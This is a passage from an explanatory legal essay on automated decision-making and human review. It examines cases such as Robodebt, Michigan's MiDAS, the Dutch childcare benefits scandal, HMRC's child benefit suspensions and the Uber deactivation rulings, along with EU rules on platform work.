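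The judgment leaves several questions open. The court used the phrases "draws strongly" and "determining role" but set no percentage. A high rate of agreement with a score is ambiguous anyway, because investigators who check each case thoroughly may still agree with a score that is usually right. The court's answer also refers to contracts, and an agency that stops a benefit isn't ending a contract. The reasoning about the meaning of "decision" does not seem to depend on a contract, but a government could argue that it does.

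It is also unclear how the ruling applies when an agency calculates its own scores. The court stressed that three parties were involved and that the lender could not explain SCHUFA's score. An agency should be able to explain its own model, so the gap in protection that troubled the judges is smaller. But it would be odd if an agency could avoid Article 22 by bringing the software in-house. The source of the score probably should not matter if staff follow the score almost every time.

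In Britain, Joan could not rely on the 2023 EU judgment in the same way, because it does not bind UK courts. However, the ICO's draft defines a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. A fraud score could fit that definition, but it would still need to have a significant effect.

### When the official's part is real but software shapes the outcome

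Suppose a DWP official has proper training, the full file and an hour for each case. She reads everything, hesitates, and suspends Joan's benefit because the risk score is high. Her involvement is meaningful, so the special safeguards for automated decisions do not apply, even though she would have decided differently without the score.

Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, looks for an answer in the duty to inquire, an older part of English public law. The duty comes from a 1970s case about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education minister ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not established whether it could do so without their help. Lord Diplock, one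 of the judges, said that courts in such cases should ask whether the minister asked himself the right question and took reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

Huq argues that the same duty applies when software materially influences an official's decision. Reasonable inquiry should then cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and should go further the more heavily the official relies on the output. A flag is a weak reason to stop somebody's income if one flag in seven is right, and a much better one if two in three are. An official who does not know how often the system's flags are right cannot sensibly decide how much weight to give them.

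The legal responsibility lies with the public authority, so it would make sense for DWP to test the system and give its staff the results, rather than expect every official to become a statistician. The argument is weaker if the official uses the score only to choose a file and then bases her finding on bank statements and an interview. It matters most for early steps such as suspension, when the score may be nearly all the evidence she has.

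Judges would enforce the duty only lightly, however. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court explained that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the necessary information. If DWP had relied on a supplier's test report without running its own trial, a judge might think this unwise but still lawful.

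The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is sufficient and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks it is sufficient, because a system's reliability may be so central to a decision that ignoring it would be irrational. A 2019 Court of Appeal ruling that relevant information matters more the wider an authority's discretion is supports his argument where an official acts on a score the authority knows nothing about. The ruling helps much less where the authority has some evidence of reliability but that evidence is poor, which is probably more common.

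The *Tameside* duty also binds only public authorities. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that it had heard about AI flagging workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. If a private company's HR manager genuinely reviews such a flag and then issues a warning, the worker can rely on neither the safeguards for automated decisions nor the *Tameside* duty, and must look to employment or equality law.

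### When the missing human hurts the individual

In an Australian tax case, the absence of a human decision worked against the taxpayer, though it might have protected him. In November 2014 a Mr Pintarich owed A$1,156,787.72 in tax, including about $335,000 in interest, according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision?* (2018). He asked the Australian Taxation Office to waive the interest and agree to a payment arrangement. According to Sladen Legal's *Decisions, decisions, decisions*, an officer typed information into a computer template, and a letter went out on 8 December. It carried the Deputy Commissioner's printed name but no signature, and it appeared to accept about $839,000 as full settlement, according to *‘It is a bad look’*, a later article on the case.

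In May 2016 the office made another decision, which left Pintarich owing interest. He argued that it had no power to do so because the letter had already decided the matter. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the first judge rejected this, finding that neither the letter nor the circumstances showed the deliberation required of an authorised officer. Appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia dismissed his challenge by two to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). According to the Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Computer-generated letters and the law* (2019), he could not rely on a machine-generated letter with no mental decision behind it. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that Justice Kerr would have found for Pintarich, but the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

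A human did take part, since an officer typed in the information. Under the ICO's draft, someone who only enters data is not meaningfully involved, so a similar process in Britain could count as an automated decision and require safeguards. In Australia, the lack of deliberation meant that there was no decision, and Pintarich, who had no way of knowing whether an official had deliberated, bore the loss. This reasoning makes it easier for an agency to disown favourable letters when it puts less thought into them.

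The majority's view has some merit, because the power to forgive a debt belongs to particular officials and a mistake in a template could otherwise give away a great deal of public money. But the tax office chose the template and could have checked the letter before posting it. The majority's reasoning might occasionally help somebody who receives an automatic penalty, because she could argue that nobody had validly imposed it. It might equally leave her without a decision that a court could review.

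Legislation can treat a computer's decision as the agency's own, as UK social security law does, so the Department for Work and Pensions would probably find it harder to disown an award its software made. A fairer general rule would require human judgment before a penalty takes effect, and hold the agency to a favourable letter once the recipient has reasonably acted on it.

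## What went wrong when welfare and tax penalties were automated?

Pintarich lost the benefit of a favourable letter because no official had really decided to send it. In the same years, another Australian agency sent unfavourable letters to several hundred thousand people under a scheme known as Robodebt, and officials had given most of those letters just as little thought.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

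The Department of Human Services developed the Robodebt scheme, and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015. According to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme was meant to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to 2010–11.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Claimants reported those earnings themselves, while the tax office usually had only an annual total from each employer. Robodebt's software compared the two, and if they didn't match, the person had to explain the difference. If the person didn't reply, or could no longer find their payslips, the software used income averaging: it divided the annual total evenly between the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings.

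Ellie, an invented student, works for 13 fortnights at A$1,000 each, then studies for 13 fortnights while claiming a benefit and truthfully reporting no earnings. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$13,000. The software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so Ellie seems to have earned A$500 in each and hidden it every time she claimed. Suppose the first A$100 of earnings in a fortnight doesn't affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. The software would calculate that she was overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and it would demand A$2,600 even though she owes nothing.

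Averaging wouldn't have inflated Ellie's debt if she had drawn the benefit all year. The correct reduction would have been A$450 in each fortnight she worked, or A$5,850 in total, while averaging would have given A$200 in each of 26 fortnights, or A$5,200. Averaging creates false debts for people who work for part of the year and claim for the rest, and a benefit for students or the unemployed will always have many such claimants. It suits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to an Austaxpolicy article by an expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission.

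Before Robodebt, a mismatch was normally a lead for an officer, who could ask the employer for payroll records. The scheme removed that officer and left claimants to find the records themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. The government wanted to pursue more cases and was counting on the money this would bring in. Staff had been pursuing about 20,000 cases a year, and at its peak the new system sent out roughly that many letters in a week.

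Officials knew from the start that the law might be a problem. LSJ, a legal magazine, reports that the Department of Social Services raised the need for new legislation in January and February 2015. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a minute that mentioned new legislation might be needed. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose the averaging or the legal doubt, and the Royal Commission found it misleading.

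### What the courts and the Royal Commission decided

Deanna Amato challenged a debt of about A$2,750, which the government had partly recovered by taking her tax refund. The government conceded in November 2019, before any trial, and the Federal Court made orders by consent. The orders declared the demand invalid because the averaged figures could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed anything. The 10% penalty on top of the debt was invalid for the same reason.

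The same reasoning would apply if a person had made the decision. An official who spent an hour on Amato's file, but had only the averaged figure to work from, would have acted just as unlawfully by signing the letter.

The concession undermined every debt that rested on averaging. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced those debts to zero, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised (APRA, 2024). The settlement, which the Federal Court approved in 2021, added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds. The claimants sought more after the Royal Commission exposed what officials knew, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In September 2026 Parliament passed legislation on the treatment of those payments, named after the second case (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

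Counts of the people affected vary, but Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. These figures don't measure all of the harm. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after receiving debt notices.

In its July 2023 report, the Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* when he received the report. The Commission also found that removing the human element at the outset was a key factor in the harm.

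That finding is correct but incomplete. An officer with the power to ring Ellie's employer would have cleared her in a few minutes, but one whose job was to check the software's arithmetic would have confirmed the result, because A$13,000 divided by 26 is A$500. Later versions of the scheme brought staff back into the process but still used averaging when payslips were missing.

The government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, some only in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. One of them, recommendation 17.1, asked it to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services. Progress has been slow:

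- The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and published its summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), that August.
- In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of leading work on a framework for federal agencies, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported.
- On 7 September 2026 an independent MP introduced her own bill, which she describes in Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would generally stop agencies automating decisions that call for discretion, according to a summary on OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government was unlikely to support it and said it was still consulting on its own version, according to press coverage on the site of Kate Chaney MP (2026).

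### An official who answered the wrong question

While ministers considered the framework, a second Australian system was cancelling people's benefits unlawfully, and this one had a human in the loop.

Jobseekers in Australia must carry out set tasks, such as attending appointments, to receive their benefit. Those who repeatedly fail can lose one week's payment, then two, and then the whole benefit. A person whose benefit is cancelled must wait four weeks and apply again. Until April 2022, the law said that an official who found a persistent failure without a reasonable excuse "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that, after this change, the official also had to consider whether cancelling the benefit was the right response to the person's failure.

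The law now required the official to answer a second question, but nobody changed the software to allow for it. She still looked into the jobseeker's excuse and, if it wasn't good enough, recorded a failure. The system then cancelled the benefit immediately, so however carefully she had investigated the excuse, she had no chance to answer the second question.

The Employment Department explained that its policy staff had assumed the department's lawyers knew how automated the process was, while the lawyers had assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording would do. Everyone believed that the amendment merely described existing practice. Quality checks didn't find the mistake, presumably because the software was doing what it had always done. Australian law treats a computer's social security decision as the department's own, but the cancellations were still invalid because nobody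 had exercised the discretion Parliament created.

The department made 985 of these unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, before it paused them in July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 46% of those affected were First Nations people, who made up 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness or mental illness. An official with discretion might have weighed these people's circumstances differently.

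By December 2025 the department had repaid 604 people A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman considered this scheme unfair too, because anyone who had lost more had to find old records to prove it, even though the error was the agency's.

The true total may be far larger than 964. Economic Justice Australia, a network of community legal centres, estimates that unlawful cancellations affected about 310,000 people between 2020 and 2024, according to The Point (2026). The Ombudsman has not endorsed this estimate, although he has acknowledged concerns about cancellations under another section of the same Act.

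The government responded by setting aside A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers who will consider each jobseeker's circumstances, The Point reported. Duggan, the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* in August 2026 that penalties for persistent failures would stay paused until safeguards, including human involvement, were in place. The department expects the penalties to return in early 2027. On 26 October 2026 it restarted two other powers, including cancellation for people who don't reconnect with the service within four weeks. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), the Antipoverty Centre objects that the department has left basic questions unanswered, and says that the rules now returning led to more than 80,000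 cancellations in one year before the pause.

Parliament had foreseen some of these problems. The same 2022 Act required the department to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias, but four years later the framework is still a draft.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's automated system went further than Robodebt's allegations of debt and found people guilty of fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency was in serious financial trouble when it automated. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). A system that could recover money without investigators must have appealed strongly to the agency.

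The agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 to look for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. Claimants who later sued in federal court, in *Cahoo v SAS Analytics*, alleged that the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped checking, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. They also alleged that it averaged earnings over a quarter and inferred fraud if someone had reported no income for one of the weeks. If so, a problem like Ellie's could have led to a finding of fraud in Michigan. The penalty could be four times the overpayment.

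MiDAS also reviewed claims going back six years, to as early as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Few people can explain a week's earnings from that long ago. Records that a newspaper obtained showed that data had failed to import, so the system often accused people without the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

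Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The well-known 93% error rate comes from the state's own review of some of those cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state's auditor found that only 8% of claimants' appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so the 8% doesn't measure how often MiDAS was right overall. The state's review is better evidence, and it confirmed more than 20,000 false findings.

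According to Bridge Michigan (2024), officials eventually admitted that they had not made sure a person checked what the software decided. An earlier Bridge Michigan article describes one claimant, Jason Doss. By February 2017, the agency had taken more than $14,000 from his pay and said he still owed nearly $70,000, almost all of it penalty and interest. He is one of many who say nobody told them exactly what they had done wrong or gave them a chance to respond before the deductions began.

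The agency agreed that month to reform its fraud process to settle a federal lawsuit. Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman and others had sued in 2015, arguing that the state had taken their property without due process. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could claim money for this, and Michigan Public (2022) reported a $20 million settlement that October. A judge approved it in January 2024. About 40,000 people had been accused, but the lawyers' list of those eligible had about 8,100 names, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The list covered people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the lawsuit began, because Michigan gives people six months to notify it of such a claim. An equal split would have given each person about $2,500 before legal fees.

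A reviewer could have reduced the damage in Michigan. An investigator who spoke to a claimant would have had some evidence of intent. But the 44% error rate in cases that involved a person suggests that many reviewers had little more information than the software used. If a failed import had left an employer's report out of the system, the reviewer would not have seen it either.

### The Netherlands had officials all along

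SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection program, linked records about people in selected neighbourhoods, from sources such as tax, benefits and housing, and used a risk model to pick out people for a closer look. Analysts then examined the results before any agency opened an investigation, and SyRI itself never imposed a penalty. The government said it linked the records because fraud often shows up only when somebody compares the records of several agencies.

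The Hague District Court accepted that aim in February 2020, but held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor residents could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The judgment did not rely on anyone having been wrongly penalised, and there is no reliable count of people harmed. A conscientious analyst could have closed weak files, but could not have fixed the secrecy the court objected to.

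The childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. Dutch parents receive an allowance that covers part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and unlawful, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. Amnesty International reported in the same year that the officials had no information about why an application had received a high score.

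The rule those officials applied was worse than the score. If parents could not prove they had paid their whole share of the costs, the authority demanded all of the allowance back. A mother who had received €12,000 but paid €200 too little of her own share would owe the full €12,000. The authority believed the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency. Parents who sent in documents often couldn't find out what was missing. If the authority decided parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it refused them a payment plan.

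Dutch politicians had demanded a tough approach to fraud. In 2013, criminal gangs were found to have brought people from Bulgaria to register for Dutch allowances and then leave, and Parliament wanted to know why the tax authority had paid first and checked afterwards. The authority responded by hunting for fraud among families, most of whom had done nothing worse than keep untidy paperwork. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and many lost homes or jobs because of the debts. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month.

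The model was only partly to blame. Some parents came under suspicion without it, and people made the decisions that ruined them. Another official at the end of the process would have applied the same rule. Parents needed an official who could ask for a missing receipt, accept it, and demand back only €200.

### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must generally live in the UK. It may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it had no dependable way to tell if a claimant had moved abroad. Travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry, offered one.

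HMRC tested the idea in 2024. The Home Office matched a sample of 200,000 claimants with airline passenger data and returned those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Both departments knew that the data included some people who had intended to fly but never boarded, so experienced HMRC staff checked payroll tax records for signs of continuing employment, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It judged 61% of them ineligible, a better result than its other child benefit checks achieved. HMRC took this as support for suspending payments before asking for proof, although it had stopped payments to about 1,400 families without finding them ineligible.

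The full scheme began in August 2025 with worse safeguards than the pilot, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The experienced staff were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary workers. The payroll check needs judgment, for example about gaps in someone's pay, and managers thought it too complicated for newcomers, so they moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. Working-level staff made this decision at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment. The matching also began to cover five years of travel instead of one, so a mother could come under suspicion for an absence that ended before her child was born. Nobody had planned this change, and HMRC noticed it only later.

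By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. People in Northern Ireland had particular trouble, because a family that flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin seemed never to have returned. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. For travel to most European countries, parents received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which HMRC had not tested on anyone.

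HMRC eventually confirmed that 59% of the suspended claimants, about 14,000 families, were eligible and that 38% were not. A National Audit Office press notice mentions only "over 8000" eligible claimants, apparently because it leaves out 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after a belated payroll check. The 38% may include some eligible parents, since HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply.

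This case offers unusually direct evidence of what a reviewer could have prevented. HMRC already held the records that cleared those 5,327 families, and its staff had been checking such records a few months earlier. The later check was simpler than the pilot's and leaned in the claimant's favour, so the pilot's check might have cleared somewhat fewer families, but it would still have spared thousands a suspension.

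HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because its staff made each suspension by hand, following guidance. In one October week, staff opened 5,240 new enquiries. The ICO's draft test requires an active review, and it is hard to see what a temporary worker could have reviewed beyond the travel match. If the workers' involvement was not meaningful, the suspensions were solely automated and the parents should have had the safeguards for such decisions. The auditors did not rule on this.

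HMRC did react quickly once the calls began. Within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, it had brought back the payroll check, set up a dedicated team for calls, and begun to let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. The scheme restarted in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It used data on ferry and rail journeys and gave parents a month to reply before any suspension.

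### Which harms could a reviewer have stopped?

| | Rule | Data | What the person had to prove | Contact with an official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaging was unlawful | Annual totals stood in for fortnightly pay | Past earnings, from old payslips | The scheme removed the officer who used to investigate |
| Australian jobseekers | The law was sound, but the process skipped the discretion | Not the main problem | A reasonable excuse | An official heard the excuse but never considered whether to cancel |
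| MiDAS | Seizure without due process | Incomplete | That a mismatch was not fraud | Little or none before deductions began |
| SyRI | Legislation breached the right to private life | Secret, so nobody outside could check it | Nothing, as most people did not know of the flag | None at the stage of the flag |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Full repayment for small shortfalls | Nationality counted as a risk | Payment of their whole share | Officials were present but often unhelpful |
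| British child benefit | The law allowed suspension | Bookings counted as journeys | Residence in the UK | By telephone, at first with documents still to send |

Bad data is the easiest fault for a reviewer to correct if she has a second source. HMRC had one in its payroll records. Michigan's reviewers would have needed to contact the employer or the claimant, because the system's records were incomplete.

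Reviewers are much less useful when the rule itself is bad. An official who conscientiously applies averaging or full repayment does the same harm as the software, but more slowly. Lawyers and ministers have to stop such a rule before it is applied, or a court has to correct it afterwards. In Robodebt, officials warned in time, but the people in charge went ahead. The jobseeker cancellations are slightly different because a reviewer who knew the law could have spotted the missing step, but nobody did in hundreds of decisions.

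Every benefit system reasonably asks people to show that they qualify when they first claim. The burden of proof becomes unfair when an agency alleges an old debt or a fraud on thin evidence, then wins by default because the person has lost a payslip or missed a message. A reviewer can change this if she can obtain the records herself or accept an explanation by telephone, but not if she simply waits for the claimant's documents.

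It also matters whether payments stop before or after that conversation. HMRC now gives a month's notice, which protects eligible families even if the reviewer is careless, because they can reply while they are still being paid. Ineligible families are also paid for longer. There were about 9,000 of them in the first rollout, and an extra month for each at £27.05 a week, the 2026–27 rate for a first child, would cost about £1.1 million, or more where families have several children. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million.

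## Can an app suspend or dismiss a worker?

An Uber driver gets his work through an app and loses it when the company deactivates his account. This is much like dismissal, but many platform workers are classed as self-employed and cannot claim unfair dismissal. Some have turned instead to Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions that software makes alone.

### Two reviewers in Kraków

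Uber told four drivers that it had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters.

The accusations began with software that applied dozens of rules to drivers' behaviour, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Biber's *Between Humans and Machines* (2024) gives the example of a driver who repeatedly cancels rides within a short time, which the software could flag as "cancellation fraud". A driver might also cancel repeatedly because their car is failing.

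Uber said that these flags went to a risk team in Kraków, Poland. According to the law firm De Clercq, staff there had to look beyond the software's information and follow internal protocols, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. As described, that is a better review than many employers offer. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this description in March 2021, but only because the drivers had not contested it. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven.

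On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", for several reasons:

- Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions. It also left their qualifications and level of knowledge unclear, as TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports.
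- The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. Their deactivation messages did not mention any specific conduct.
- Uber offered no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to after a temporary block and before a final decision, a gap that WageIndicator's *April 2023* also records.
- Uber's own privacy statement said that it used automated decisions to deactivate users it had identified as fraudulent.

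The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the court thought made real human intervention plausible. I find that a little generous to Uber, since the interview doesn't prove that the interviewer could have kept him on. Still, it gave him a chance to answer the accusation, and Uber could not show that the other drivers had one.

The court found that Uber had failed to prove that the Kraków staff's work mattered, but it did not find that they had left the files unread. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company, since a driver in London cannot know what happens in an office in Poland. Uber replied that its human review was meaningful and that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020. The judgment doesn't establish how carefully Uber reviewed other drivers' cases.

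### Penalties short of dismissal

An app can also punish a worker while leaving his account open. Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, automatically docked drivers' pay when its system classified a ride as invalid. In 2021 the District Court held that these deductions were automated decisions with a significant effect, and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind them. The court was not persuaded that Ola's system for detecting irregularities had such an effect by itself.

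The Court of Appeal went further in 2023, ordering Ola to explain the "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles it used to allocate work, and treating Uber's automated pricing as a series of decisions that together determined a driver's income. A driver with a bad score might therefore have a claim even if the only effect was fewer rides.

Both companies argued that explanations would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court found a complete refusal disproportionate, because the companies could describe the factors and their general weight without revealing everything. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, calls the result a partial victory, since the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. The driver whom Uber had interviewed did not get the explanation the other three won. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not fully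 complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, according to the EU agency Eurofound.

Pay is now the subject of a separate collective action. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its claim, argues that Uber unlawfully automates fares and the allocation of rides. Consultants working for the claimants estimate, in preliminary figures, that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch sample ended up earning less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year.

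### The €825 million fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The French regulator had received a complaint in 2020 from 171 drivers, made through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority took the lead because Uber has headquarters in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million and €290 million over other matters, and Uber is also contesting those fines.

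The decision covers Uber's practice between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes two kinds of automatic block. The software temporarily deactivated a driver's account when it flagged possible fraud. It could also deactivate an account temporarily if customer ratings were too low, and permanently if they stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

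Uber calls the fine disproportionate. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, sets out its reply:

- Suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare, were usually brief, and Uber did not make them permanent without human review.
- It never automated permanent deactivations for low ratings.
- Few people were affected, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

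Uber also says the authority examined policies the company dropped years ago, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). The authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

The GDPR lists the number of people affected among the factors that determine a fine, but the figure of 126 covers only one year of the period and only drivers with low ratings. It leaves out everyone the software blocked for suspected fraud, probably a larger group, and the authority has not published its own total. The trade publication PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half the legal maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October.

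The two sides disagree about whether software closed accounts permanently. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports a narrower denial, that Uber no longer closes accounts this way. The appeal judges may have to establish what happened to the 126 drivers.

### No human and a token human

The 2023 ruling and the 2026 fine concern different faults. In 2023 Uber could point to employees who had supposedly decided to close the accounts, but it could not show that they had played a real part in the decision. In 2026 the Dutch authority found that nobody had taken part.

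The difference matters because a single case of suspected fraud can involve two decisions. Software might block a driver on Friday night, and the risk team might decide on Monday whether to close his account for good. If someone reviews the case carefully on Monday, the closure is a human decision, but the driver has already lost a weekend's income because of an automated one. Uber's defence that people reviewed permanent deactivations for fraud therefore doesn't apply to the complaint about temporary ones.

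It is also easier to prove that no human took part. A regulator can see from a company's system configuration that the block takes effect without anyone's approval. To show that a reviewer had only a token role, the regulator needs to know what she could see, how long she had to decide and whether she ever disagreed with the system.

### Foodinho's scores and messages

The Italian data protection authority has fined Foodinho, the delivery firm that runs the Glovo app in Italy, twice. The €2.6 million fine in 2021 concerned rider scores based partly on feedback from customers and restaurants and on how riders worked at busy times. Riders with high scores could choose their shifts first, so those with low scores could be left with little work even though no one had suspended them. The regulator objected that the firm lacked safeguards for riders and had not done enough to check that the scores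 were accurate and fair.

The authority fined Foodinho another €5 million in November 2024. It had opened an investigation after a young rider died in a road accident while working in 2022 and the company sent his account a message saying it had deactivated him for breaking its terms. The authority found that Foodinho sent riders whose accounts it blocked a standard message that did not tell them they could contest the decision. It ordered the company to rewrite these messages, among other changes.

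A person who read the message before it went out would surely have stopped it. Human review is harder to apply to the scoring system, because the score affects a rider a little every day and there is no single moment for a reviewer to step in. Foodinho would need to test the score and let riders challenge the ratings that went into it.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) is plainer than Article 22 of the GDPR. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule protects self-employed people as well as employees, and a platform cannot avoid it by arguing that the worker consented or that the contract makes an automated decision necessary.

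The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. That protection addresses the Spanish regulator's concern about pressure on reviewers who disagree. At least every two years, the platform must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how its systems' decisions affect workers.

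A worker can ask for an explanation and speak to a contact person who can discuss the facts. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes the worker's account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a specific written answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it cannot, pay compensation.

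These rights apply whether software took the decision or only supported it. This removes the odd result in the Uber case, where the driver who had met a human was entitled to less information than those who had not. However, the rights to an explanation and review do not cover self-employed workers who count as "business users" under a separate 2019 EU regulation, whose own rules are weaker. Platforms may well argue that many drivers are business users.

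The directive doesn't say how much a human must do before suspending a worker. It requires the people who oversee the system to have competence and authority, but they need not be the people who make each decision. Courts will probably have to ask the same question as the Amsterdam judges, and a platform that keeps no record of what its staff considered will struggle to answer it. It is also unclear whether a score like Foodinho's, which puts a rider at the back of the queue for shifts, "restricts" the rider's account.

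Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive does not normally bind a private company directly, so a courier in a state that missed the deadline generally cannot sue his platform under it. He can still rely on the GDPR, and national judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. The European Commission can also take the state to court, but this would not quickly restore a courier's account. The directive does not apply in Britain, where many of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked.

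### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

A person who sells clothes through an online marketplace or lives on advertising from her videos can also lose her income when a platform suspends her account. She isn't usually a platform worker under the directive, but the EU's Digital Services Act may help her. If a platform suspends her for illegal content or for breaking its terms, it must give her reasons and at least six months to file a complaint, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and the platform may not make it "solely on the basis of automated means". Very small platforms are generally exempt.

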